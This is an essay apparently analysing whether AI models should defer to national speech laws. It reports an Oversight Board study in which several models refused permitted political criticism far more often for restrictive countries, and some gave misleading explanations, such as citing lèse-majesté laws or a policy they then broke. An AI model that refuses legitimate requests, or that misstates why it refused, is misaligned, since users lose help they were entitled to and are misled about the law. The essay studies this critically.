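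The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions on Facebook and Instagram, briefly surveyed developers' policies in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) as background to its tests. The report notes that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, xAI and OpenAI all tell their users not to break local law. These terms make users responsible for complying. Taken literally, they cover a Thai student who asks for a rude limerick about the king as well as someone planning a fraud.

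The Board also notes that Google's AI Principles and Anthropic's original constitution have referred explicitly to human rights, but it finds it unclear how AI companies deal with national laws that conflict with international human rights standards. Social media companies have faced this problem for two decades, and some publish the government requests they receive. The Board wants AI companies to publish the requests that affect what a model will write.

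### How the Oversight Board tested ten models

The Oversight Board wanted to know whether national laws against political criticism affect what AI models will write for people in other countries. It chose five "restrictive" jurisdictions that actively punish some criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five "permissive" ones that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The permissive group could include places with old laws against insulting officials, as long as nobody enforced them.

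The researchers picked four targets in each jurisdiction: a high office, a named person, an institution or ruling party, and the government in general. For Thailand, these included both "the King" and King Vajiralongkorn by name. They sent each of the ten models seven requests about every target, five times each. Of the 14,000 attempts, 476 failed for technical reasons, leaving 13,524 responses.

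The researchers sent all the requests in English from an internet address in Australia to models running mainly on servers in the United States. They reached the models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services and turned off those services' content filters. They gave each model a general instruction to be helpful and follow the user's instructions exactly. Software classified each response as refusal or compliance, and its labels matched human reviewers' on about 97 percent of a test sample.

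| Type of request | What the prompts asked for | Refused, permissive | Refused, restrictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political criticism | A protest flyer against the target; a limerick satirizing it | 14% | 34% |
| Opinion | Yes or no: has the target done a good job, are there good reasons to protest against it, should the user support it | 41% | 41% |
| Violence | An argument that violence against the target is justified; a satirical limerick depicting or endorsing it | 94% | 92% |

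Only the gap for political criticism was statistically significant. The Board estimated that the odds of a refusal (refusals divided by fulfilled requests) were about 8.6 times higher for restrictive jurisdictions, with a confidence interval of 2.75 to 27.1, after allowing for differences between AI models, jurisdictions and targets. Because the study covered only ten jurisdictions, it provides good evidence that a gap exists in these places but not a precise estimate of its size.

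The Board used "refusal" more broadly than people usually do. It counted a flyer as a refusal if it was neutral about its target, and a limerick if it didn't mention any faults. Some users whose requests it recorded as refused would therefore have received a poem about the king of Cambodia that didn't criticize him.

### Which models refused

The average conceals large differences between models. The Board's text gives these figures for the flyers and limericks, with the models' full version names restored:

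| Model | Developer | Refused, permissive | Refused, restrictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |

The other two models were Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 mini.

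A model can treat countries equally by refusing rarely or by refusing everywhere. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash wrote everything the researchers asked for in this category. GPT-5.2 refused nearly a quarter of the requests in each group, which doesn't fit OpenAI's Model Spec very well. The Spec allows political content for a broad audience as long as it isn't designed to manipulate a particular group, so a flyer criticizing the British government would normally be allowed.

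Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused none of these requests, while its Gemini 3 Pro refused 30 percent of those about restrictive jurisdictions. If Google had decided to apply Thai or Saudi speech law to users everywhere, both models would probably have refused some of these requests.

The Oversight Board also describes how three models responded to requests involving named leaders. The table shows how many of five flyer requests each model refused.

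| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| King Sihamoni, Cambodia | Not given | 5 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
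| King Charles III, UK | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Donald Trump, US | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With five attempts for each leader, a difference of one or two may be chance, but the difference between Vajiralongkorn and Charles is hard to attribute to chance. Both are kings, so royal status alone doesn't explain it.

The results for Turkey and Taiwan fit the Board's account less well. Turkey prosecutes people for insulting the president, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against Erdoğan. Taiwan has strong protection for free speech, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions, ahead of one that the Board had classed as restrictive. The Claude models were the main reason. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5 percent of the critical requests about Taiwan, against 47.5 percent for the other permissive jurisdictions, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 47.5 and 7.5 percent.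 (Several other rows in the Board's table on Taiwan seem to have the wrong labels, since they don't match the percentages in its text.)

### The reasons the models gave

Some refusals cited the law. Asked for a flyer against the king of Thailand, Gemini 3 Pro replied that it could not produce content that criticizes him "or violates lèse-majesté laws" (laws against insulting a monarch). The Oversight Board found references to such laws in this model's reasoning for almost all requests about the Thai and Cambodian monarchs. DeepSeek V3.2 declined to criticize the Saudi government partly because the material might break Saudi law. Llama 4 Maverick gave a similar reason for China, but often wrote only that it couldn't help.

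Other refusals cited a general policy that the model didn't follow consistently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a flyer against Erdoğan, saying it couldn't make protest materials about any world leader, "regardless of country." It then wrote all five flyers against Trump. Gemini 3 Pro gave similar explanations for refusing flyers about Xi and bin Salman but wrote every flyer about the leaders of the permissive jurisdictions.

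The Board rightly warns against treating these explanations as the cause of the refusal. A model produces a plausible reason the same way it produces the rest of its answer. The explanations can still mislead people. Someone in Sydney who reads that a chatbot cannot violate lèse-majesté laws may conclude that Google has agreed to enforce Thai law in Australia, or that the flyer is illegal there. The study supports neither conclusion.

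Gemini's reply resembles the notice that OpenAI promises, but it lacks the most important part, a real legal requirement behind the omission. To make such notices reliable, a company has to record the restrictions it imposes and base the wording on that record, because a model's own explanation may cite a law that had nothing to do with its behavior.

### What the models thought of governments

The opinion prompts come closest to testing moral deference, because they are about whether a government deserves support or protest. The models were equally likely to answer for both groups of jurisdictions, but when they gave a yes or no, they were more likely to recommend supporting a permissive government than a restrictive one. They were also more likely to answer that there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government than against a permissive one. The Oversight Board found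 no significant difference in their answers on whether a government had done a good job.

When it answered, Llama 4 Maverick never recommended supporting the governments of restrictive countries, though it should have if it had absorbed their official views. Its reasoning also nearly always mentioned human rights. Yet it gave answers against protesting in all five restrictive jurisdictions.

Concern for the user's safety explains much of this. Across all the models, 232 responses advised against protesting in restrictive jurisdictions, and 133 of them (57 percent) explicitly mentioned risk, compared with 18 of 145 (12 percent) for permissive jurisdictions. But the prompt asked whether there were good reasons to join a protest. The danger of arrest is a reason to stay home, but it doesn't remove the reasons to join. A model that answers "no" because the police may be violent is therefore presenting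 a safety warning as a judgment on the protesters' cause. The prompt required a yes or no, which probably encouraged such answers, though the models could also include an explanation.

Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4 Fast account for most of the difference on support, and Llama and the two DeepSeek models account for most of the difference on protest. The two Claude models and two OpenAI models contributed little because they so often declined to give an opinion. Claude's refusals fit Anthropic's stated aim of training it to be politically even-handed.

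All 60 of DeepSeek V3.2's usable responses about China favored the Chinese authorities, as did 84 percent of R1's 56. Only 2 percent of R1's responses about Turkey favored the Turkish authorities, so R1 does not favor every government that restricts speech. Since DeepSeek has to satisfy Chinese regulators, deliberate training is a more convincing explanation for its models' answers about China than for Gemini's answers about Thailand.

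Responses to requests involving violence varied little by jurisdiction, except with Grok 4 Fast, which refused 89 percent of these requests for restrictive jurisdictions and 61 percent for permissive ones. Gemini 3 Flash was the most likely to argue that violence against the authorities was justified, and did so 46 percent of the time. It drew on ideas such as the right to revolution and just war theory.

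### Why the models treat countries differently

The Board doesn't claim to know the cause. A company might have trained its model to respect certain laws or to avoid putting people in danger. The model might also have learned the pattern from what people write about each country. All three could operate at once.

The evidence for deliberate compliance with foreign law is weak outside China. The two Gemini models behaved too differently to reflect a single company policy, and a policy based on law would have covered Erdoğan too. But chance associations in the training data are a less likely explanation for consistent behavior. The Oversight Board suggests that weak patterns may come from that data and more consistent ones from later training, when developers teach a model which requests to accept. Gemini 3 Pro's repeated references to lèse-majesté might come from this later training even if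 Google never gave it a rule about Thai kings, because training a model to avoid illegal activity in general could be enough to produce them.

Caution about safety has more support, because the models refused flyers more often than limericks, and people can be arrested for handing out a flyer. The flyer request said there was a protest in the country concerned, and neither it nor the general instruction mentioned Australia. For Thailand, a model could reasonably have assumed that the user was in Bangkok, or at least that someone there would carry the flyer and might go to prison for it.

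This weakens one of the Board's main conclusions, that demonstrators in Brisbane who wanted to protest against China or Saudi Arabia might get less help from these models, although their protest would be legal. That may well be true, but the study never asked for a flyer for a protest in Brisbane. The limerick request avoids this problem because it doesn't mention a protest, but the headline figures of 14 and 34 percent combine the limerick and flyer requests. A better test would keep the target the same and move the protest from Bangkok to Brisbane. If the refusals disappeared, concern for people in Thailand would be the likely cause. If they continued, there would be much firmer support for the Board's worry about restrictions spreading abroad.

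Risk to the user can't explain all the refusals. The Claude models often refused to help with protests against the president of Taiwan, even though such protests are safe. Where protesting is risky, a model could write the flyer and warn the user, who could then decide whether to take the risk.

Training data may explain cases that the other two accounts can't. Articles about the Thai monarchy frequently mention the law against insulting it, so a model could learn to connect the two. English-language newspapers often criticize Erdoğan, which gives a model many examples to imitate. Much of the writing about Taiwan concerns its dispute with China, so a model might treat any Taiwanese political subject as delicate. No one has tested these guesses directly, but they would explain the Turkey and Taiwan cases better than a rule based on each country's law.

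The comparison is also limited because the five restrictive jurisdictions differ from the others in more than their speech laws. Freedom House, an American organization that rates political freedom, classes all five as "not free," and protesters there face dangers that have little to do with any particular statute. The study therefore can't separate the effect of a speech law, such as a ban on insulting the king, from the effect of living under a government that jails its opponents for many reasons.

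The results also come from particular models tested under particular conditions. Consumer apps add their own instructions and filters, so a person using the Gemini app in March 2026 might have seen more or fewer refusals than the Board did. Developers have since replaced many of the models, but the general pattern has appeared in newer ones. The American models that Liu and colleagues tested, most of them more recent, were also more reluctant to help with peaceful political activity in China than in a foreign democracy. Those requests also placed the activity inside China, so they don't answer the Brisbane question either.

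### The language of the question

The Board asked every question in English, so its figures don't show what answers a Thai or Turkish speaker would get. The same model can treat the same subject differently in another language. Osmonbekov, for example, described American models as more favorable to Beijing in Chinese, which also makes the training-data explanation more plausible.

Language also works as an accidental connecting factor. A Chinese speaker in Vancouver may get answers closer to Beijing's position than her English-speaking neighbor does, although Canadian law governs them both. Neither OpenAI's rules on legal compliance nor a notice about omitted content would address this difference, because no law required it and the model may not have omitted anything it can detect.

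The Oversight Board's most useful recommendation for this problem is that developers check their models for speech restrictions learned by accident. Developers could ask a model the same political question about different countries and in different languages, then compare the answers before release. OpenAI already publishes tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec, and it could check the answers against its promise that localization won't change the balance of facts. A developer that found differences could then decide whether the model should warn a user in Bangkok about the law while still helping one in Brisbane.

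## Does the case for deference depend on democratic enactment?

The case for moral deference largely depends on democratic enactment. The best-known arguments for deferring to a legislature assume that the people who live under its laws had a fair chance to choose it. If they didn't, there may still be reasons to obey a law, but much less reason to treat it as a guide to what is right. Even a healthy democracy sometimes passes laws against people who had no say in them, so a country's overall democratic record can be misleading.

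### The argument step by step

Thayer's essay relies on elections less than one might expect. One of Thayer's reasons for restraint is that constitutions entrust the first judgment to the legislature, which would also apply to a legislature that nobody freely elected. China's constitution, for example, gives lawmaking power to the National People's Congress.

Voters matter more at the end of the essay, where Thayer wants responsibility for bad laws "brought sharply home where it belongs." Moyn and Stern (2025) connect his rule to a theory they call educative democracy, in which a people learns to govern itself partly by living with its own mistakes. The electorate was narrow when Thayer wrote in 1893, since very few American women could vote for Congress and southern states were taking the vote away from Black men.

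The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron made elections central in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006). He argues that courts should not be able to override legislation about rights, but he limits this conclusion to societies that meet four conditions:

- Democratic institutions work reasonably well, and all adults can vote for the legislature.
- Courts also work reasonably well, and their job is to settle lawsuits and uphold the rule of law, not to represent voters.
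- Most citizens and officials are committed to individual and minority rights.
- People who share that commitment still disagree, substantially and in good faith, about what it requires.

Waldron imagines a citizen who loses a vote about rights and asks why she should accept the result. Telling her the result was right won't help, because she disputes that. A better answer is that she had the same vote as everyone else in choosing representatives, and that her representative had the same vote as the others. She would get a worse answer if a court had made the decision, because judges also settle their disagreements by majority vote, but she had no comparable say in choosing them.

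Waldron uses abortion as an example. In 1966 members of the British Parliament debated the bill that became the Abortion Act 1967, arguing directly about the fetus, the woman and the dangers of illegal abortion. He thinks they dealt with the moral question better than the Supreme Court did in *Roe*, where the justices spent much of their opinion on history and precedent. His argument applies only if all four of his conditions hold, although there may be other reasons to keep courts from overriding legislation.

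In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Christiano starts from the premise that everyone's interests matter equally. But people disagree about what equal treatment requires, and their judgment tends to favor their own interests. People must therefore be able to see for themselves that their society treats them as equals, which Christiano calls public equality. A ruler who treats people as equals only by his own standards does not meet this requirement. An equal vote does, because everyone can see it. A person who then sets aside the result because she thinks she knows better is treating her fellow citizens as inferiors. For the same reason, an elected assembly loses its authority when it takes away some citizens' votes or basic liberties.

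These writers were not discussing AI, but their reasons can be combined into an argument that an AI should defer. The premises marked "democratic" hold only where elections are free.

1. Reasonable people disagree in good faith about a moral question.
2. A community needs a common rule on the matter anyway.
3. The constitution gives a legislature the job of making that rule.
4. The people bound by the rule had an equal say in choosing the legislators. (Democratic)
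5. Anyone who overrides the legislature therefore puts her own judgment above that of her equals. (Democratic)
6. Voters can see who is responsible for a bad law, learn from the mistake and elect someone else. (Democratic)
7. An AI answering a moral question is enough like a judge or a citizen for the same reasons to apply to it.

The conclusion is that the AI should give weight to the legislature's answer unless no reasonable person could hold it.

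Without free elections, the argument for deference rests only on the facts that people disagree, that they need a common rule, and that some body has official power to make one. Those facts may be enough to explain why people under a military junta should drive on the side of the road it chooses, but they are no reason to think the junta's curfew is just.

The comparison between an AI and a judge or citizen is doubtful even in a democracy. In Waldron's account, a citizen who loses a vote has a reason to accept the result, but she can still think it wrong and campaign for repeal. Christiano objects to overriding a democratic decision, and criticism doesn't override it. Democratic enactment therefore seems necessary for moral deference but isn't sufficient.

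### Why legal alignment also relies on democracy

Researchers whose main aim is to defend AI's compliance with the law rely on similar premises. Kolt and colleagues say that legitimate processes produce legal rules "at least in democratic societies governed by the rule of law." They point out that members of the public can contact legislators, comment on proposed regulations and serve on juries. They also claim that users, developers and policymakers all want AI to follow the law, provided that legitimate institutions enacted it.

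Democratic law has a clear advantage over the policies companies write for their own models, because the public has some control over the law. The law's advantage is much less clear in China, where companies such as Baidu and Alibaba helped write the safety requirements for chatbots and no elected body voted on them. Replacing a company's own policy with those rules gives a user in Chengdu no more say over what the model tells her.

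*Law-Following AI* makes a similar comparison in its section "Law-Alignment Is More Legitimate Than Value-Alignment." The paper's argument about preventing abuses of government power depends less on elections than on whether the law restrains the government. If a country's law allows the police to detain people for organizing a petition, an agent that refuses only illegal orders will help detain them.

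AI could also weaken the democratic case for deference. Kolt and colleagues worry that law will lose some of its legitimacy if AI systems write or interpret much of it, because people would no longer be making the rules themselves. If legislators used a chatbot to draft an abortion statute and the chatbot later cited that statute as a reason to think abortion wrong, it would partly be deferring to its own earlier output.

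### Thayer's exception for state laws

Thayer meant his rule for a court reviewing a legislature of equal rank, such as the US Supreme Court reviewing an act of Congress or a state's highest court reviewing a statute under the state's own constitution. He called such bodies co-ordinate. When federal judges test a state law against the federal Constitution, he wrote, "the departments are not co-ordinate, and the limit is at a different point." The judges then represent the higher government and must apply the Constitution as they understand it, so they can strike down a state law even if the legislators' reading was reasonable.

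Thayer's exception makes his rule hard to extend to a chatbot. Congress and the Supreme Court get their powers from the same constitution, and the same people can amend it if they dislike what either does. The Texas legislature and a model made in California have no such relationship. The Texas constitution didn't create the model, and Texans can't vote out the people who trained it, although their legislature can regulate it.

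A foreign court is probably a closer match for an AI model than a federal court. It may apply Texas law to a contract signed in Houston, but it doesn't have to consider that law wise. A developer might instead compare its model to a federal court, with the company's published principles in place of the higher constitution. Under Thayer's exception, the model would then apply its own best reading of those principles and owe the Texas legislature no special deference. The comparison would also rank a private company's document above Texas law without voters' approval.

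One reply is that the user does belong to a polity, so an AI that works for a Texan should take on her relationship to Texas law. But a Texan has no duty to think her legislature is right about abortion, so an AI that took on her relationship to the law would also be free to disagree with the legislature.

Thayer's rule fits better when a government itself uses the AI. Suppose the Texas health department uses an agent to process license applications, and the agent's reading of the state constitution suggests that a licensing statute is invalid. The agent is working within the state's own institutions, and officials answerable to voters can correct it. It has good reason to report its doubts to a lawyer and to apply the statute unless the conflict is very clear. This is still a case of compliance, and nobody has asked the agent whether the statute is morally right.

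### A resident who cannot vote

A nurse from Lagos working in Dublin in 2018 could not vote in the referendum that removed Ireland's constitutional ban on abortion, because only Irish citizens may vote in referendums. The result still determined what care she could get. Waldron's answer to the losing citizen doesn't apply to her, because she had no vote.

Christiano's theory helps explain the nurse's complaint. He thinks people owe one another an equal say when their basic interests are closely linked in a shared society, and she pays Irish taxes, rents an Irish flat and depends on Irish hospitals. A tourist on a weekend trip to Dublin has much less at stake and can't reasonably complain about having no vote. But the tourist also owes Irish democracy very little deference about what to think about abortion.

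An AI that strictly followed the equal-say premise would defer to Irish law when the nurse's Irish neighbor asked about abortion, but not when the nurse asked. Its answer to the nurse would change the day she became a citizen. It is hard to see why anyone would want an AI to behave this way.

A developer could avoid this by treating a vote as evidence. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more reliable than any one voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If 10,001 voters each have a 51 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. This evidence would be as useful to the nurse as to her neighbor.

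The same mathematics can work in reverse. If each voter has only a 49 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 2 percent of the time, and nobody knows whether voters do better or worse than chance on abortion. Voters also listen to the same priests, parties and newspapers, so their judgments are far from independent. And if votes are evidence about morality, an AI should combine the Irish result with those from Missouri, Virginia and everywhere else and give all its users the same answer, which would no longer be deference to local law.

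### Minorities shut out of politics

John Hart Ely, an American constitutional scholar, argued in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980) that judges should leave most choices to legislatures but step in when the political process breaks down. It can break down when people in power block others from replacing them, or when a majority, out of hostility, denies a minority the protection it gives itself. Ely was building on a footnote in *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), in which the Supreme Court suggested that courts might need to look harder at laws that reflect prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities."

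Pakistan's treatment of the Ahmadis shows why this matters for an AI. Ahmadis consider themselves Muslims, but in 1974 the National Assembly amended the constitution to declare that they are not. Pakistanis had elected the assembly in 1970 in a vote widely regarded as fair, and no member voted against the amendment. To vote today, Ahmadis must register on a separate list as non-Muslims, which most refuse to do. An AI that asked only whether an elected assembly had passed the amendment would defer to it, but an AI that followed Ely would not.

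Uganda's Anti-Homosexuality Act has both defects that worried Ely. It punishes a minority that most voters dislike, and its ban on promotion makes it dangerous to campaign for repeal. Even if Ugandan elections were fair, the people the Act harms most could not safely ask other voters to change it.

Waldron answers such concerns by distinguishing losing a vote from being oppressed. The people whose rights are at stake in a decision are often not the people who vote against it. Women, for example, vote on both sides of abortion referendums. But he accepts that if most of the majority care nothing for a minority's rights, his third condition fails and his argument doesn't apply. He and Ely would probably agree about the Ahmadis, but are more likely to disagree about laws that reflect a milder prejudice, where Ely gives judges a larger role.

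Kolt and colleagues raise a similar difficulty with tax laws that mainly harm a politically weak minority. They are certain that an AI should not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination, but they leave the tax case open. They warn that if AI systems pick which laws to follow, the law may no longer apply equally to everyone.

Abortion is an even harder case, because people disagree about who the excluded group is. In April 2024 Arizona's Supreme Court ruled that the state could enforce a near-total ban dating from 1864, when Arizona was a territory and no woman there could vote. The legislature repealed the ban within weeks. Ely had suggested that courts might strike down old laws that disadvantaged women so that a modern legislature could reconsider them, and the Arizona ban seems a natural candidate.

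But Ely was also a critic of *Roe*. He pointed out in a 1973 article that although few women sat in American legislatures, no fetuses did. If a fetus has the moral status of a person, it belongs to the most completely excluded group, and a permissive law deserves the closest suspicion. If it doesn't, the concern is for the women who couldn't vote. An AI can't use Ely's test to decide how much weight to give an abortion law until it has decided whether a fetus has that status, which is the question the law was supposed to help it answer.

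### Courts, agencies and colonial statutes

Much law comes from bodies other than legislatures. Poland's parliament passed a restrictive abortion law in 1993 that still allowed abortion for severe fetal anomalies. In October 2020 the Constitutional Tribunal struck down that exception, which had covered 1,074 of the 1,110 legal abortions in Polish hospitals the year before. A group of 119 members of parliament, mostly from the governing party, had asked for the ruling, so they obtained a major change without having to win a vote on it.

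Under Waldron's argument, the 1993 statute has a better claim to deference than the ruling. Kolt and colleagues have a broader view of what makes law legitimate. They value courts and agencies partly because these bodies must give reasons for their decisions, which helps the public oversee them. An AI designer would have to choose between these views before the AI could say anything about Polish law, or about *Obergefell*, which also came from judges.

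An agency's rules are at most as democratic as the body that authorized them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acts under statutes passed by an elected Congress, so its 2023 decision to let clinicians prescribe mifepristone by video has some indirect democratic support. But the FDA was judging whether the drug was safe to supply that way. It had no mandate to decide whether abortion is right, and an AI should not treat its rule as a judgment on that question. The Chinese ministries behind the *Interim Measures* have a weaker claim to democratic support, because the legislature that empowered them was not freely elected.

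It may be unclear whether any elected body has ever approved a colonial statute. Jamaica is a democracy, but its ban on abortion dates from an 1864 act, passed when very few Jamaicans could vote. Every parliament since independence in 1962 has left the ban in place, which may signal acceptance, but legislatures leave old laws alone for many reasons, including lack of time and fear of an angry minority. In 2011 Jamaica's elected parliament adopted a new charter of rights with a clause that protects existing laws on abortion and sexual offenses from challenge under the charter. That vote is some evidence that members supported the ban, though they did not re-enact it.

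India provides a clearer case. In 1927 the colonial legislature made it a crime to insult a group's religious beliefs with the deliberate aim of outraging its feelings. In December 2023 India's parliament replaced the whole colonial penal code but kept this offense. The offense now has the backing of an elected parliament, although the lower house passed the new code while nearly 100 opposition members were suspended. An AI trying to judge whether a law has democratic approval would do better to look for a later vote like this one than to treat decades without repeal as consent.

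### A popular law in an autocracy

A law can have popular support even if it was not democratically enacted. The Pew Research Center reported in 2013 that about three-quarters of Pakistani Muslims thought blasphemy laws were necessary to protect Islam in their country. If deference is meant to respect what a people believes, it might seem unfair to ignore that support because a general shaped the laws. Kolt and colleagues trace some of the law's authority to broad public support for the institutions that make and enforce it.

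However, support is hard to measure where opposition is dangerous. In January 2011 a bodyguard murdered Salman Taseer, the governor of Punjab, for criticizing the blasphemy laws. Two months later gunmen killed Shahbaz Bhatti, a government minister who had also called for reform. A Pakistani who tells a pollster that the laws are necessary may well mean it, but he has had little chance to hear anyone argue the opposite in public. An equal say includes the chance to hear the other side and persuade people, and polling them afterward doesn't give them that chance.

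If popularity were enough to justify deference, an AI would not need statutes. It could consult opinion polls directly, and it would have to follow them in democracies too, even when they contradicted the law.

A vote may reveal little about moral opinion even when the procedure is sound. Denmark abolished its blasphemy law in 2017, but in December 2023, after a series of Quran burnings, its parliament voted 94 to 77 to ban the public mistreatment of important religious texts. The government defended the ban mainly as a way of reducing the threat of terrorism and protecting Denmark's relations with other countries. An AI that told a user in Copenhagen that burning a Quran is wrong because parliament banned it would be mistaking a decision largely about security for a moral judgment.

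### How the choice of index changes the answer

To limit deference to democratic law, an AI would need some way to tell which countries are democracies. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, collects ratings from thousands of experts and sorts countries into four groups in a scheme called Regimes of the World:

- In a **closed autocracy**, citizens can't choose the head of government or the legislature in multiparty elections.
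- An **electoral autocracy** holds multiparty elections, but they are not free and fair, or people lack the freedom of speech and association that would make them meaningful.
- An **electoral democracy** has free and fair multiparty elections and a sufficient degree of those freedoms.
- A **liberal democracy** also has courts and a legislature that restrain the executive, equal access to justice, and protection for individual liberties.

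To count as a democracy, a country must score above 0.5 on V-Dem's electoral democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, and pass separate tests on its elections. V-Dem counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024, and only 29 of the democracies were liberal.

The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research company, scores countries out of ten. It calls those above 8 full democracies and those above 6 and up to 8 flawed democracies. Freedom House rates countries as free, partly free or not free. The table shows how all three rated four countries for 2024.

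| Law | V-Dem | EIU | Freedom House |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, constitutional freedom to have an abortion (2024) | Liberal democracy | Flawed democracy | Free |
| Argentina, abortion on request up to 14 weeks (2020) | Electoral democracy | Flawed democracy | Free |
| India, ban on insulting religious beliefs (re-enacted 2023) | Electoral autocracy | Flawed democracy | Partly free |
| China, *Interim Measures* on generative AI (2023) | Closed autocracy | Authoritarian | Not free |

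Whether an AI defers to these laws depends on which index its developer uses and where the developer draws the line.

| Rule for the AI | France | Argentina | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defer only to V-Dem's liberal democracies | Yes | No | No | No |
| Defer to all of V-Dem's democracies | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Defer only to the EIU's full democracies | No | No | No | No |
| Defer to the EIU's full and flawed democracies | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

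Every rule gives the same answer for China, but India's law, which covers more than 1.4 billion people, counts under only one. The strangest result is for France, which the EIU rated a full democracy for 2023 but scored at 7.99 for 2024, just below the threshold. In March 2024, the French parliament voted 780 to 72 to put abortion in the constitution. Under the strictest EIU rule, an AI would stop deferring to that decision because France later went through a period of unstable government.

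When a country is reclassified, it also matters which year's label an AI uses. El Salvador adopted its total abortion ban in the late 1990s, and V-Dem moved the country from electoral democracy to electoral autocracy in 2021. An AI that relied on the current label would have deferred to the ban in 2020 and stopped after the move, although the ban had not changed. An AI that relied on the date of enactment would instead consider how democratic the country was when the assembly voted for the ban.

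The AI should look at the year of enactment if deference depends on an equal say in making the law, and at the present if it depends, as Thayer's argument does, on voters' ability to learn from a mistake and correct it. A careful designer would require democracy at both dates, but many laws would then fail, including any abortion ban from 1864, because women could not vote when legislators adopted it.

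A graded scale would avoid some of these sudden changes. The AI could give a law more weight the higher the country's score, so a fall from 8.07 to 7.99 would make almost no difference. But somebody would still have to decide how much moral weight a score of 8 deserves, and none of the indexes was designed to determine that. They also rate whole countries, so Texas, Missouri and New York would all get the American score, however fairly each state draws its legislative districts.

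### Does this make AI companies the judges of governments?

A democracy test would require an unelected AI company to decide which governments deserve moral weight, and the company would mark down some governments that had won elections. In 2021, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, dismissed the country's low ratings from V-Dem and Freedom House as the work of "self-appointed custodians of the world." He would probably object just as much if an American company built those ratings into a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of Indians.

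The company also has money at stake. A developer that hopes to sell a chatbot to the UAE's government has a reason to choose an index or threshold that favors the UAE, because it could lose that large market if it rates the country poorly.

The best defense of the test is that a company can't avoid judging governments if its model defers to law at all. Giving every country's law equal weight is also a judgment about governments, and a much less plausible one, because it treats a general's decree and a free referendum as equally good reasons for a moral answer. The company can still limit its discretion by adopting an outside index, publishing the threshold before applying it to any country, and letting governments and users challenge the result. It can also apply the test only to moral deference, not to reporting the law or complying with it.

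This defense works against someone who wants the model to defer to every government, but less well against someone who doesn't want moral deference at all. A chatbot that explains the law, sets out the moral arguments and leaves the user to decide can treat questions from Delhi and Paris the same way, without its developer having to decide whether India is a democracy.

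## What reasons remain for following undemocratic law, and when do they run out?

Some reasons for following law don't depend on elections. A military junta that takes power usually leaves the traffic code alone, and drivers have as much reason as before to stop at a red light. The law may help people do what they should be doing anyway, or give them rules stable enough to plan by. Outsiders may have reason to be slow to condemn another people's institutions, and a company may want to keep its users out of prison. These reasons can justify a good deal of compliance and some withholding, but they give almost no support to moral deference, and they run out when a law is unjust enough.

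### Law that helps people do what they already should

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that someone has authority over you if you will probably act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by working things out yourself. This test, which he called the normal justification thesis, doesn't mention elections. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* (Hershovitz 2003) illustrates it with a sick man who knows nothing about medicine. He already has reason to take whichever drug will cure him, and he is more likely to take the right one if he follows a doctor's orders. The doctor therefore has authority over him about drugs, though perhaps not over a colleague who knows the disease better.

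A government can also pass the test by coordinating people, as when it decides which side of the road they drive on. Officials who can get everyone to use the same side have authority over that choice even if they know nothing special about roads, and this is as true of a junta as of a parliament.

Suppose the junta bans all criticism of the army. People already have reasons to find out whether officers are stealing public money, to warn one another and to argue about what to do. The ban makes it harder to act on those reasons, so it fails Raz's test. A narrower ban on calling for attacks on an ethnic minority might pass, because people already have reason not to take part in a massacre. The threat of prison does give critics of the army a reason to keep quiet, but the test counts only reasons that exist apart from the order.

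Censorship also makes the test hard to apply to anything else the junta does. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, points out that on Raz's account people are justified in following an authority only if they can know it is legitimate, and she doubts that they often can. Someone who wants to know whether the junta's drug regulator is competent needs reports of patients it has harmed, and a censor would remove those reports.

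Critics complain that Raz's account would give authority to a sufficiently rational and expert dictator. Hershovitz thinks the account misses the difference between a government and a doctor. Few patients care how a doctor arrived at the right treatment, but people object when a government decides important matters in secret, even if it decides well. *The Limits of Razian Authority* finds this objection stronger than the complaint that Raz sets no limits on what an authority may order.

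*Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes an experiment that complicates the objection a little. Participants did a tedious task for money and paid 30 percent of their earnings in tax, which went to organizations on a list of ten. They could give up part of their earnings for a say in which ones received the tax, and they paid more for rules that gave them more influence. But most of them expected the others to choose recipients they liked too. Engel and his colleagues concluded that participants wanted a say mainly to get the result they wanted. A choice among charities is a mild test, though, because participants did not risk losing any rights.

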